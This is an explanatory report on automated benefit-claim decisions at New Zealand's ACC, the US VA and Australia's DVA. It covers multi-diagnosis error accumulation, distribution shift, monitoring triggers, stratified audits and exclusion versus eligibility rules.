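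The judgements on one claim are rarely independent. If someone invents an accident, the system may wrongly accept all five injuries for the same reason. All five judgements on a claim will be right between 90% of the time, if the errors never occur together, and 98% of the time, if they always do.

ACC's threshold doesn't allow for this accumulation, because it applies to each diagnosis and not to the whole claim. Ten diagnoses at 97.8% would all pass, but if their outcomes were independent, the chance that staff would have accepted all ten would be only about 80%. A stricter threshold for longer forms would fix this, but it would further increase referrals of people with several injuries.

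*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on simulated patients with one to four conditions each. The models either received the full medical record or interviewed the patient, asking up to 20 questions. An answer counted as correct only if it named every condition and no others. When the models had to ask questions, none found the exact set in more than 10% of cases overall.

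Even with the full record, accuracy fell as the number of conditions rose. The table compares two models' results on two sets of patients with the results expected from the single-condition score if errors were independent. DDXPlus is a collection of artificial patient records, and ePOCT+ is a set of diagnostic rules for children.

| Conditions | Gemini-3.8-Flash on DDXPlus | Prediction | GPT-5.6 on ePOCT+ | Prediction |
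|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | – | 39% | – |
| 2 | 23% | 58% | 24% | 15% |
| 3 | 4% | 44% | 12% | 6% |
| 4 | 0% | 33% | 10% | 2% |

Gemini's accuracy fell much faster than independent errors would explain, while GPT-5.6's fell more slowly. One likely reason for the slower fall is that models often added wrong diagnoses for patients with only one condition, so the single-condition score was already low. An organisation therefore can't rely on the arithmetic to predict how a particular system will behave, and has to test that system directly on multi-condition claims.

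The missing conditions could be found. A logistic regression, the same kind of model that ACC uses, recovered between 79% and 99% of the exact sets of conditions from the DDXPlus records. Its task was easier than it would be with real patients, because Kesmen and colleagues mostly built each patient by pooling the symptoms of the separate diseases. But that also makes the language models' failures more striking, because the diseases in these combinations hardly interacted.

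GPT-5.6 tended to settle on one explanation. In a test with two equally severe conditions, it found the one whose symptoms came up first in the consultation about twice as often as the other. Asking more questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. After 20 questions, it had found an average of 1.9 conditions in patients who had four. Telling the models how many conditions to look for didn't solve the problem.

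Ordinary tests can hide this weakness. A test that gives credit for naming any one of the patient's conditions gets easier as the number of conditions rises, because there are more right answers. This comparison also leaves out the strongest models of late 2026. The problem hardly arises in ACC's cover decisions, because the diagnoses are already on the form. It matters more for a system that has to find someone's conditions in a long medical record.

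### Rules that count injuries

ACC does take combinations into account after it has accepted a claim. It uses a separate set of models and rules to decide how much help each person needs (ACC, 2022). People who need active support are assigned to one of four teams, ranging from "Enabled Recovery", where people largely manage for themselves, to "Partnered Recovery", where people with specialist needs have a dedicated case owner.

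The rules check for the most serious cases first. A claim goes to Partnered Recovery if the model puts the probability of a serious injury above 4%, or if any diagnosis is on ACC's list of complex ones. Of the remaining claims, those that meet any of these conditions go to "Supported Recovery", which also provides a dedicated case owner:

- the claim includes a diagnosis that ACC has assigned to that team;
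- the model expects the person to need weekly compensation for a long time, with a limit of 120 days in the 2022 documentation;
- the claim has many diagnosis codes and many injury sites;
- the claim has many diagnosis codes and one of the injuries is to the head.

The last two rules are interactions that ACC wrote by hand. A large number of codes isn't enough by itself, perhaps because doctors sometimes use several codes for the same injury. If the injuries are also spread across the body, the person is more likely to have trouble with everyday life. A head injury could have a similar effect, since someone with concussion may struggle to manage appointments for several other injuries.

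One model, which predicts whether someone will need social rehabilitation such as home help, equipment or changes to their house, has a more specific interaction. Its prediction goes up if the same diagnosis appears on both sides of the body. A person with one broken wrist can usually still wash and dress, but someone with two may need help.

Rules that count injuries avoid the shortage of examples. ACC may have no past claim with a particular set of seven injuries, but between 2020 and 2024 it accepted 11,108 claims with exactly seven approved injuries, and a counting rule can draw on all of them. Such a rule is crude, because it treats seven minor bruises the same as seven fractures unless another rule separates them.

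Velek, Splinter and colleagues (2026), in *Counting co-occurring diseases to predict mortality is as accurate as multimorbidity indices*, used data on older adults in Rotterdam to compare a simple count of ten chronic diseases with seven indices that give each disease or drug its own weight. In all seven comparisons, the count and the index performed about equally well at predicting mortality. In one, the index scored 0.74 and the corresponding count scored 0.75, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1.

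But age and sex alone scored 0.72 in the same comparison, and neither the indices nor the counts made estimates of an individual's risk much more accurate. Velek and colleagues suggest that counts are useful for ranking patients, for example in triage. ACC similarly uses its count to set priorities, such as whether someone with seven injuries gets a case owner, and staff can move the person to another team later. The same count would be a poor basis for deciding whether an accident caused the injuries.

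### A calculator for combined disabilities

In some benefit systems, the law makes the payment depend on the combination of conditions. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) compensates veterans for disabilities from their military service, and its Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) decides the claims. *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026), by VA's Office of Inspector General, describes two such rules. A veteran with one disability rated at 100% may get an extra "housebound" payment if the other disabilities come to at least 60%. Staff also must not rate the same disability under two diagnostic codes, which VA calls "pyramiding". An additional diagnosis can therefore raise the payment a lot or not at all, depending on what else is on the claim.

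The rules are most complicated for special monthly compensation, which VA pays for certain severe disabilities and combinations of them, such as blindness in both eyes or the loss of two limbs. Its levels are lettered, with half-steps between some. At the rates from December 2023, a veteran without dependants received $4,651.06 a month at level L and $10,697.23 at the highest level. Staff must grant the payment to any veteran whose disabilities qualify, even without a request.

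Staff find these rules hard to learn, so VA requires them to use a calculator. They enter the disabilities, and the calculator works out the level, the payment codes and the paragraphs that describe the qualifying conditions. For several years VA had two versions. The older one, from 2011, was a separate tool whose results staff had to copy by hand. The newer one was part of VA's rating software and filled in the results automatically.

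VA OIG's *VBA's Special Monthly Compensation Calculator in the Veterans Benefits Management System* (2025) examines a November 2023 complaint that the newer calculator got several combinations wrong. The inspectors tested the combinations in the complaint and others they chose using their own judgement. None came from an actual veteran's claim, but all could occur in one. For each combination, the inspectors compared the newer calculator's output with the legally correct result and with the older calculator's output.

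The newer calculator was wrong about every combination in the complaint and several that the team had added, while the older calculator gave the right answer every time. The errors affected levels from L to the top. Most of the wrong payment codes would have underpaid the veteran, by $132.74 to $4,170.59 a month. The largest error comes to about $50,000 a year. One code would have overpaid by $373.18 a month.

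In one of VA OIG's two examples, a veteran can perceive only light with the right eye and has 5/200 vision in the left, which means seeing at five feet what most people can see at 200. This qualifies for the level halfway between L and M. The calculator showed that no special monthly compensation was due, which would have cost the veteran $1,153.65 a month.

The other example is a veteran who has lost the use of both feet and one hand. The correct result is level M plus a further payment called K, but the calculator displayed a message saying the request had failed. This error is less dangerous than an incorrect result of "no compensation", which looks like any other result. When the request fails, the member of staff knows that there is no answer and has to find another way to get one.

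Nobody knows how many veterans lost money. Staff might have noticed an error or used the older calculator, and a second person had to sign any decision above level L. The review didn't search for affected veterans, and the inspectors couldn't tell which calculator staff had used without opening individual files.

The cause is also unknown. VA had converted the calculator's rules to a new version in 2023, and the old version was no longer available, so officials couldn't say whether the conversion had introduced the errors or they had been there for years. If VA had kept the old rules, it could have found out by running the same combinations through both versions.

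This calculator applied written rules and hadn't learned from past claims, so a shortage of examples can't explain its errors. VA OIG considered it unfeasible to test every combination because there were so many and the eligibility rules had changed repeatedly over several decades. It tested only the current rules and didn't estimate the calculator's overall accuracy.

The number of combinations grows quickly. For each arm, the level can depend on whether the loss is at the hand, elbow or shoulder, which makes four possibilities including no loss. Each leg and each eye also has four. As a rough count, these six body parts give 4^6, or 4,096, combinations, not counting the need for daily care, other disabilities or earlier versions of the law.

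A computer could quickly run all 4,096 combinations, but someone would still have to know the right answer to each. VA could have run both the older calculator and the new one on every combination and asked experts to examine only the combinations where the two disagreed. This wouldn't have revealed mistakes both calculators shared, but it would probably have found the errors described in the complaint before they affected any veteran's payment.

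VA told staff in October 2024 to use only the older calculator and switched off the newer one. In October 2025, VA OIG closed its recommendation for a plan to test the calculator further. Its recommendation to correct the known errors was still open as of May 2026.

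## When incoming claims stop resembling past claims

VA officials couldn't tell whether a change to the calculator's rules had caused its errors. A model that learned from past claims can start making errors even if its software stays the same, because the claims change. ACC's data ended in 2016 and the system started in 2018, so every claim the model decides is newer than its data. ACC left out claims from before 2010 because it found them less useful for predicting outcomes, and the claims from 2010 have presumably become less useful since then.

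The claims a model receives may differ from those it learned from, which statisticians call a distribution shift. This shift can make an ordinary claim atypical, even if the injury itself is not unusual.

### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* be the information on a claim form and *y* the correct decision. The probability of receiving a particular form that calls for a particular decision has two equivalent formulas, in which the vertical bar means "given":

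*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*) × *p*(*x* | *y*)

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) defines covariate shift and target shift by which factors of the joint distribution of inputs and labels change. Concept drift can be defined the same way.

- In covariate shift, *p*(*x*) changes but *p*(*y* | *x*) doesn't. ACC receives a different mix of claims, but the correct decision on any given claim is the same as before.
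- In target shift, *p*(*y*) changes but *p*(*x* | *y*) doesn't. Declines become more or less common, but the claims that ACC should decline look the same as before.
- In concept drift, *p*(*y* | *x*) changes. The same form now calls for a different decision.

*Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) found examples of all three in a US health insurer's records. The pandemic changed the mix of inputs in 2020, when visits to doctors' offices and emergency departments fell and remote appointments became more common. The rate of an outcome also changed, as the share of patients who had a colonoscopy within the next three months dropped from 1.2% to 0.8%.

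A clear example of concept drift came in 2019, when Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, stopped paying for inpatient consultations. The share of patients with congestive heart failure who had an inpatient consultation within three months fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. Among all patients, the share fell only from 0.52% to 0.35%. The patients were probably no healthier than before, but heart failure had become a much weaker predictor of a consultation.

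Real changes seldom fit one definition exactly. The pandemic altered the mix of inputs and the rate of colonoscopies at the same time.

### What reweighting can repair

Suppose 80% of past claims were sprains and 20% were cuts, and the model wrongly accepts 0.2% of the sprains and 1% of the cuts. Its overall error rate is 0.36%. If new claims are half sprains and half cuts, the error rate rises to 0.6%. ACC could work this out without any new decisions by giving each past claim a weight:

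*w*(*x*) = *p*_new(*x*) / *p*_old(*x*)

A sprain gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a cut gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted error rate on the old claims is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 1% = 0.6%. The method works because *p*_old(*x*) cancels out. ACC could also use the weights when it builds a model, so that cuts count for more.

Weighting the outcomes can correct target shift in the same way. ACC created such a shift when it raised the share of declined claims in its modelling data from 4% to 15%. To undo this, each declined claim would need a weight of 4/15 and each accepted claim a weight of 96/85. Without these weights, a claim with a 99% chance of acceptance would score about 96%. ACC doesn't say whether it corrected the scores, but a threshold chosen by testing would account for the difference.

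The cancellation fails if *p*_old(*x*) is zero. *Stratified Learning* (2021) states that reweighting requires every kind of new case to occur in the old data. For a disease with no past claims, the formula divides by zero, and there is no past claim to weight. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the old data then leave the average outcome for the new cases arbitrary. If the records contain no claims for a disease, they are equally consistent with a rule of accepting all such claims and a rule of accepting none.

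Having only a few similar past claims is not much better. Suppose a condition appears on ten of ACC's 12 million past claims and now makes up 1% of new ones. Each of the ten gets a weight of 12,000, and a single error among them adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimated error rate of the whole system. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that standard weights can be unstable when data is limited. Kimura and Hino describe ways to shrink them, such as taking the square root, which reduces 12,000 to about 110. This makes the estimate steadier but biased, because the condition then counts for far less than its share of new claims.

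Analysts can also drop cases with too little overlap. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that this changes the population under study, which defeats the purpose if the unfamiliar cases are the ones of interest. ACC's frequency floor also removes these cases from the model's work, but staff then decide them.

Chen and Xia's own method compares new cases with similar old ones instead of identical ones. That could help with a new code for an old injury, but ACC would need a sensible measure of similarity between diagnoses and correct decisions on some of the new claims, which only staff can supply. Concept drift also requires new decisions from staff. If the law has changed, for example, the old decisions are out of date however ACC weights them.

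### How ordinary claims become atypical

If doctors' software switched to a new set of diagnosis codes, a claim for a sprained ankle would reach ACC under a code with no past claims, and the frequency floor would presumably send it to staff. The same would happen to claims for every other injury until ACC matched the new codes to the old ones.

Ji and colleagues found a similar problem in insurance records. Between 2017 and 2018, laboratories changed their formula for estimating kidney function and recorded the results under different codes. A model built on 2017 data could correctly predict poor kidney function in 2018 and still be marked wrong because the result appeared under another code. After the researchers merged the six codes into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models did about equally well on 2018 data.

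A change in the law can be harder to notice. In October 2022, New Zealand extended ACC cover to certain injuries that mothers suffer during childbirth. ACC had probably declined most earlier claims for these injuries, so an unchanged model would send the new ones to staff, who could apply the new law. A law that narrowed cover would be more dangerous. The model would keep accepting claims for a diagnosis that ACC had accepted thousands of times, and the frequency floor wouldn't exclude them because the diagnosis isn't rare.

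New occupational diseases can cause either problem. In its 2019 review, ACC noted that it might soon have to adjust its rules for gradual-process claims to pick up silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust. A new code for such a disease would fall below the floor. But doctors may record the first cases under a common code before anyone has recognised the disease, and those claims would look like past claims in the model's data.

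The claim form can change too. ACC warned in the same review that a project called "dynamic lodgement" might add or remove some of the models' key inputs. In the earlier example, a single suspicious word put John's claim below the threshold. If a new form replaced the free text with tick boxes, the model would no longer receive that word and would accept the claim.

ACC would notice a new set of codes within days because the referral queue would fill up. Missing text or a narrower law would shrink the queue or leave it unchanged, and the automation rate might even rise.

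### How much accuracy models lose

ACC tested its model on claims from late 2016, which fall within the period of the modelling data. *Drift Happens* (2026) warns that a model can do well on such a test and still fail on later data. For each period, the paper builds a model on all data up to that point and tests it on every period, which shows how accuracy changes as the gap between training and test data grows. ACC could have built a model on claims from 2010 to 2013 in the same way and tested it on 2014, 2015 and 2016. It also had claims from 2017 in reserve.

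Earlier benchmarks such as Wild-Time (2022) compared a model's accuracy on data from its own period with its accuracy on later data. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) argues that the difference is hard to interpret because the later cases may be harder. Ji and colleagues dealt with this by training one logistic regression on last year's data and another on this year's, then testing both on data from this year. If the newer model did significantly better, they counted the prediction task as shifted.

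This comparison covered 1,010 tasks involving 242 diagnoses, procedures and laboratory results between 2015 and 2020. Only 9.7% of the tasks had shifted for patients as a whole, mostly in 2020, but 93.0% had shifted for at least one subgroup.

The 93.0% probably overstates the practical problem. An algorithm searched for the worst-affected subgroup in each task and could use the outcome to define it, so an insurer couldn't always identify those patients in advance. The default setting also counted differences even if they were only slightly above 0.01 on the usual scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. Even so, the large gap between the two percentages suggests that an average is a poor guide to which claims have changed.

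Watching only for a drop in the accuracy of last year's model missed 61 of the 98 tasks that had shifted for patients as a whole, and it flagged 35 others. For example, the 2019 model for colonoscopies did better in 2020 than in 2019, but a model built on 2020 data did better still.

Xiong, Guo and colleagues measured the loss over longer periods in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026). They built models of suicide risk from Boston-area hospital records from 2005 to 2021, a period that included a change of diagnosis codes and the pandemic. They compared each older model with a new one on the same patients and expressed the loss as a share of the new model's advantage over guessing.

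| Model | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on all years so far | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| Logistic regression on a single year | not given here | over 17% |
| The researchers' own method | 2.6% | 7.7% |

A loss of 12.1% means an old model scores about 0.76 where a new one would score 0.80. The decline is gradual, and pooling several years of data, as ACC did, slowed it. But Xiong and colleagues had grouped related diagnosis codes, which probably reduced the effect of the new coding system. ACC gives each code its own weight, and its reviews in 2019 and 2020 don't mention rebuilding the cover model.

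Moving a model to a new place can reduce its accuracy, much as using it for years can. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a model built on census data from Nebraska to predict who had public health insurance was 13.7% less accurate in Louisiana on average, and 19.4% less accurate in a subgroup that made up half the population there. A model that predicted which patients would have to return to hospital lost 6.1% of its accuracy on average at a new hospital and 15.4% in one large subgroup, partly because the two hospitals had extracted the number of emergency visits differently.

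Newer models still have this problem. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets, including tabular foundation models, which learn from many tables in advance and need no further training on a new one. These did very well on small datasets, but tuned older methods beat them on datasets with more than 100,000 rows and on cases from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. ACC has millions of claims and keeps receiving new diagnoses, so both weaknesses would matter there.

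After the researchers controlled for size, a time gap between training and test data did not significantly change how the foundation models ranked. But a ranking can't show whether all the models got worse together. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that language models did better on text from years close to their training data, and that accuracy fell faster on later text than on earlier text. Looking up similar past cases may not help much, because *TabDivER* (2026) found that the closest matches often had outdated outcomes.

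### ACC's rebuild trigger

ACC's main safeguard against shift is the weekly check of about 650 automatically accepted claims. If a checker doubts a claim, a cover assessor reviews it, and ACC counts a false acceptance only if the assessor declines it. Nicholson Consulting, which helped build the models, advised ACC to rebuild them if it found more than 30 false acceptances per 20,000 checks. ACC measures this over a rolling 30-week period. The earlier figure of seven in 37,000 checks is far below that rate, and the worst 30-week period up to October 2019 had five false acceptances.

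The trigger is 0.15%, which is lower than the 0.35% error rate in ACC's own tests. At 0.35%, ACC would have expected 71 false acceptances in 20,000 checks and would have had to rebuild the model almost immediately. The two rates differ mainly because the checkers don't see information that arrives after registration.

The rolling period also delays the response to a sudden change. If the error rate jumped to 0.5%, the checks would find about three errors a week, so the count would take roughly ten weeks to pass 30. By then the system would have wrongly accepted around 1,900 claims.

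Errors in a small group of claims might never reach the trigger. Suppose 0.1% of automatically accepted claims belong to a group in which half the acceptances are wrong, and ACC checks 20,000 accepted claims at random. About 20 of the checked claims would come from the group, and about ten of those would be errors. With the usual four errors from other claims, the total would be about 14, less than half the trigger. At ACC's volumes, the group would produce about 850 false acceptances a year. Even if every acceptance in the group were wrong, the expected total in the sample would be 24, still below the trigger.

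If ACC lowered its trigger and investigated whenever it found more than ten errors, it would catch this group about 80% of the time, with a false alarm in roughly one 30-week period in 500. Having a member of staff read the errors would probably help more, because they would notice that ten of the 14 were alike. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes tests for such local declines when overall performance stays stable.

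ACC's checks don't appear to be random, however, because its 2023 procedure limits them to claims just above the threshold. This is efficient in a stable period. In ACC's tests, the diagnoses that scored between 97.73% and 99.09% made up 11% of those accepted at the lower threshold but 47% of those that ACC later declined. But concept drift can make a very high score wrong. If a new law excluded a diagnosis that ACC had always accepted, those claims would score far above the threshold and the checks would miss them. The procedure also describes the checks as probably temporary, to end once ACC is confident in the system, but past accuracy is a weak reason to stop checking for future changes.

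In 2018, ACC planned to monitor both the scores and the variables behind them for concept drift, but in December 2020 it still couldn't easily track the variables. Scores alone still have some value. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a way to detect drift by comparing predicted probabilities with actual outcomes, without access to the model's internals. But ACC has an independent decision only for claims that staff have seen. When it accepts a claim automatically and nobody checks it, the recorded outcome is the model's decision, unless ACC later revokes cover.

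This also makes rebuilding the model less reliable. An unnoticed false acceptance would enter the new data as a correct one, so the rebuilt model could learn the same mistake.

During the 2020 lockdown, ACC lowered its threshold to raise automatic acceptances from 90% to 95% of non-specialist claims, because its offices were closed and it was worried about staffing. People were probably having different accidents at the time, so the model was handling a larger share of claims when its data was likely to be a poorer guide. The number of checks also fell, because fewer claims arrived. ACC considered the drop immaterial, and false acceptances stayed far below the trigger.

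Rebuilding the model isn't always the right response to an alarm. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that apparent drift can come from corrupted data, which a rebuilt model would then learn from. ACC had a similar case with its Accident Description Service. Weekly monitoring found unusual results after updates to the claims software, and ACC traced them to the software rather than the models.

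A full rebuild can also harm some groups. When Singh and colleagues rebuilt the Nebraska model for everyone in Louisiana, its overall score rose from 69 to 73 out of 100. Updating it only for the affected subgroup and the variables that had shifted raised the score to 75. This limited update also did better in the subgroup where the full rebuild performed worst, though the estimates for that subgroup were very uncertain.

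### Checking more of the unusual claims

ACC could find the hypothetical group much more easily by checking more of the group's claims. The table compares 20,000 random checks with a plan that reserves 200 of the 20,000 for the group, assuming an error rate of 0.02% outside the group.

| | All checks random | 200 checks reserved for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked in the group | 20 | 200 |
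| Expected errors in the group | 10 | 100 |
| Likely range for the group's error rate, given those errors (95% confidence) | 27–73% | 43–57% |
| Expected errors elsewhere | 4 | 4 |

Statisticians call the second plan a stratified audit. The reserved checks take less than a third of one week's work and hardly affect what ACC learns about other claims.

ACC would have to weight the results, though. Dividing all 104 errors by 20,000 gives an error rate of 0.52%, over seven times the true figure. To get the correct estimate, ACC would multiply each group's error rate by its share of accepted claims and add the results, which gives 0.999 × 0.02% + 0.001 × 50%, or 0.07%. This is the same reweighting as before, but it works here because the audit guarantees some checked claims from the group. ACC would also need a separate trigger for each group, since the overall rate is still below 0.15%.

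ACC did stratify one audit, its pre-launch expert review of declined claims, aiming to take 30 claims from each tenth of the score range. The expert agreed with staff on all 20 claims that belonged in the test from the lowest tenth, and on eight of 13 from the highest. ACC learned something about high scores from the audit, which it couldn't have learned from checks near the threshold, but the audit didn't separate rare diagnoses from common ones.

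The main difficulty is choosing which groups to check. ACC could reserve checks for diagnoses just above the frequency floor, codes with a sudden rise in claims, and injuries affected by a new law. It would still need some random checks, because nobody can list every group in advance.

Small, gradual changes are harder to find. Suppose ACC divided its diagnoses into 400 groups and checked 50 claims in each, again 20,000 in total. A group with a 50% error rate would be obvious. But suppose the normal rate were 1% and one group's rate rose to 3%. An alarm set at three errors would catch that group only about 19% of the time, and five or six normal groups would set it off by chance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* lists detecting gradual decline in subgroups with limited data as an unsolved problem.

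## Written rules that send claims to staff

An exclusion rule is a written condition, such as an accident more than a year ago, that sends any claim meeting it to staff, whatever score the model gives. The rule applies before the system accepts a claim, while audits find errors only afterwards. People can write a rule without any past claims, so it can cover a new law or a newly recognised disease before the model has any data on it.

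### What the rules test

ACC's rules use several parts of the claim form.

| Test | ACC example |
|---|---|
| Claim type | An injury caused by medical treatment goes to a specialist team |
| Diagnosis code | A few codes for hearing loss from noise at work go to the hearing-loss team |
| Keyword | "Yawn" in the accident description lowers the score |
| Lodgement delay | ACC receives the claim more than 12 months after the injury |
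| Missing data | The form has no diagnosis, or doesn't give the injured side of the body |
| Impossible data | The accident happened before the person was born |

ACC's *Your Official Information Act request* (2022) describes rules for eight specialist types of claim: dental, fatal, gradual process, hearing loss, mental injury, sensitive (sexual abuse), treatment injury and self-inflicted injury.

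A keyword in one of these rules can force referral, whereas in the probability model it only lowers the score, so a claim with a very safe diagnosis might still pass. Either way, the software matches words without understanding the context. ACC's Accident Description Service, for example, reduced "bit" to "bite" and recorded an animal as the cause when a "bit of" something had hit the person. ACC corrected this by making words like "wood" and "glass" count against an animal. The error affected accident coding, not referrals, but the same mistake could easily occur in an exclusion rule for animal bites.

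The delay rule comes from ACC's *Complicated claim definition* (2018), which treats a late claim as complicated even if the injury is ordinary. ACC confirmed in *Your Official Information Act request* (2025) that the system still held all complicated claims automatically.

The probability model has a slightly different limit. It gives every delay of more than 360 days the same weight, because people sometimes enter the right day and month but the wrong year, which can make a sprain from yesterday look a year old. Such a claim goes to staff, who can correct the date. A claim that really is 362 days late gets the same weight, although it doesn't yet count as complicated under the written rule.

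ACC's *Verify claim information*, a staff procedure from October 2023, sets different rules for missing and contradictory data. If the diagnosis is missing, staff get it from the provider and the claim continues to the automated decision. But if the accident date falls before the person's birth or after their death, staff also make the cover decision. The mistake may be in ACC's own records, which sometimes list a living person as dead.

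### The order of checks

ACC's *Assess Claim for Cover* (2024) adds three reasons for referral: an accident overseas, dates that need checking, and a possible duplicate claim. The following rule set simplifies the whole arrangement.

```
STEP 1: FIX THE FORM
if required information is missing
or the diagnosis is outside the provider's competence:
    staff resolve the problem
    start again

The second step lists the reasons for referring a claim to staff. A reason is added if the claim has a specialist type, the delay is more than 12 months, the accident happened overseas, the dates contradict each other, the claim may be a duplicate, or any diagnosis fails the score test. More than one reason can apply to the same claim.

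STEP 3: DECIDE
if reasons is empty:
    accept
else if the claim has one specialist type:
    refer to that team
else if it has several specialist types:
    use the tie-break rule to choose a team
else:
    refer to general cover staff
```

A claim goes to staff if there is even one reason for referral, however strong the case for accepting it. For example, a sprained ankle claim with a 99.8% probability of acceptance still goes to staff if it is 14 months late.

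The checks in step 2 can run in any order, because none of them can remove a reason another has added. Step 1 must come first because it changes the data. In step 3, the order affects only which team receives the claim. ACC's *Claim Lodgement* (2024) lists a separate rule for claims that match several specialist types, such as a dental injury that a dentist caused during treatment.

The software lists every reason for referring a claim, although stopping at the first would save a little computing time. ACC wants staff to have the full list so that they can settle as many problems as possible in one call to the claimant or provider. The list also helps ACC evaluate its rules. If a rule is never the only reason for referring a claim, ACC could delete it without changing which claims go to staff.

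The order of the rules would matter much more if ACC added rules that accept claims. Suppose a rule immediately accepted claims with diagnosis S572 and ran before the other checks. It could then accept a claim filed two years late.

Every referral rule also sends some ordinary claims to staff by mistake. If ACC had 20 rules and each wrongly referred 0.5% of ordinary claims, independently of the others, together they would refer about 9.5% of them, even though each rule would look harmless on its own.

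### Conditions nobody thought of

ACC mainly uses an exclusion list, so a claim continues to the model unless a rule stops it. Under an eligibility list, the software may decide only claims for listed conditions. A claim for a condition that nobody thought of goes to staff under an eligibility list, but under an exclusion list it reaches the model and may be accepted.

ACC's frequency floor partly closes this gap by sending a claim to staff when its diagnosis code has too few past claims. But it doesn't catch an unfamiliar problem that a doctor records under a common code.

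Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs (DVA) uses an eligibility list to decide whether military service caused a condition. According to DVA's *Applying streamlining procedures*, the department can generally accept certain conditions without further investigation because the circumstances of service are well known and acceptance rates are very high. GovLawTech's *Decision Ready Processing*, which documents the software behind these decisions, reports that the list grew from three conditions to 40, which together accounted for about 77% of initial liability claims.

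A listed condition can still have restrictions. For post-traumatic stress disorder, anxiety disorder and adjustment disorder, only "warlike" service counts towards an automated recommendation. Time in the reserves or cadets doesn't count for any condition. DVA also had to define how to count days served. An early version of the software left out the last day of each period, but DVA later included it, partly because this favours the veteran and partly because staff expected it.

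An eligibility list's main drawback is that it sends many ordinary claims to staff. Between late December 2017 and June 2018, the Australian system put only 671 of 6,421 claims, or 10.5%, on a fast track. GovLawTech's *AI-assisted Condition Mapping* attributes much of the difficulty to descriptions from veterans and their doctors, which rarely matched the wording of the listed conditions closely. A veteran might write "bad knee" where the list had a medical name, and staff then had to contact the veteran to find out which condition they meant.

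DVA began using software to match descriptions to listed conditions. This allows more claims onto the fast track, but the software can also match an unusual condition to a common one on the list. The claim then loses the protection the eligibility list was supposed to provide.

Organisations can list both the claims that qualify and the claims that are excluded. VA's archived page *What is the Decision Ready Claim (DRC) Program?* gives six types of claim that qualified for a faster decision, followed by a long list of exclusions. VA excluded veterans who were in prison or living abroad, unsigned applications, and claims for conditions it had already denied. Few of the exclusions concern rare diagnoses. A VA specialist still decided every claim in the programme, so a mistake in the lists didn't lead to an automatic payment.

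Under Australia's newer arrangement, set out in DVA's *Ch 3 Liability*, DVA can accept certain conditions almost automatically if the veteran claimed on or after 1 July 2026, has a formal diagnosis and meets the other criteria. It doesn't if there is proof that something outside service caused the condition, or if another exclusion applies.

An exclusion list is reasonable for ACC, which accepts about 97% of claims and loses little on most claims it wrongly accepts. For an organisation that declines more claims or makes larger payments, an eligibility list seems safer, though it will be slower at first.

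### Measuring a rule

ACC evaluates its claim-type rules with two percentages:

accuracy = target claims the rule caught / all target claims

efficiency = target claims the rule caught / all claims the rule caught

Statisticians call these recall and precision. ACC's use of "accuracy" is confusing because the word usually means the share of all decisions that are correct.

ACC typically receives between 40,000 and 50,000 new claims a week. Suppose 500 of one week's 45,000 claims are really for treatment injuries. A rule refers 750 claims to the treatment-injury team, and 450 of them are for treatment injuries. Its accuracy in ACC's sense is 450/500, or 90%, and its efficiency is 450/750, or 60%. The rule misses 50 treatment-injury claims and sends the team 300 claims that belong elsewhere. In the usual sense it is 99.2% accurate, because it handles all but 350 of the 45,000 claims correctly,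 but that figure doesn't reflect the extra work for the team.

Judging a rule requires both percentages. Referring every claim would give perfect accuracy but an efficiency of about 1%, and referring a single, obvious case would give perfect efficiency but miss nearly all the atypical claims.

In its 2019 review, ACC found that the hearing-loss rule did very well on both measures, because the relevant codes apply only to hearing loss from noise at work. The rule for gradual injuries from work scored around 80% on both, probably because a wrist strained in a fall may get the same code as one strained by months of typing.

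Treatment injury, the largest specialist type, had low efficiency soon after the system started. The rule referred claims in which the provider had ticked the form's treatment injury box. Many providers ticked it wrongly, so the specialist team had to sort through the extra claims. The providers may have thought the box meant an injury that needed treatment, although ACC doesn't give their reasons.

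ACC kept the rule, explained the box to large providers, and improved the connections between its computer systems. Efficiency rose steadily during 2019. ACC could have ignored the box unless a code or keyword supported it, but would then have missed real treatment injuries that had no other sign on the form.

Another answer on the same form, the sport involved, was more reliable. In May 2019, ACC began using the sport the doctor or patient had entered, if any, instead of the one its model had predicted from the description. ACC said this improved the data because the answer came from people who knew about the accident. Asking people directly seems to work well when the question is clear to them, but "treatment injury" is a legal category that a busy clinic can easily misunderstand.

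Some of ACC's percentages are misleading. The dental rule looked more efficient than it was because staff couldn't remove a wrong dental label from a claim. It also looked less accurate than it was because the rule was meant to find only complex dental claims, while the label applied to all dental claims. Accuracy appeared low for sensitive claims because many arrived on other forms and never went through the rule.

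More generally, missed claims that nobody notices make a rule appear to catch a larger share of claims than it does. Suppose there are 100 gradual-process claims and the rule catches 80. Staff later discover five of the other 20 and label them correctly, but the remaining 15 stay in the records as ordinary injuries. ACC would calculate that the rule catches 80 of 85 claims, or 94%, when the true figure is 80%.

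Efficiency is easier to measure than accuracy because a specialist reads every claim that the rule catches. In ACC's *Assess cover for hearing loss claim*, staff first confirm that the claim is for hearing loss. To measure accuracy equally well, ACC would have to read a random sample of the claims that no rule caught. For its regular checks, ACC instead selects claims that scored just above the threshold.

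### What to leave to the model

ACC's expert review of 329 apparent model errors helps show what rules should handle. By ACC's count, business rules would have removed 200 of the errors first, 119 were true model failures, and ten were claims that staff had wrongly declined.

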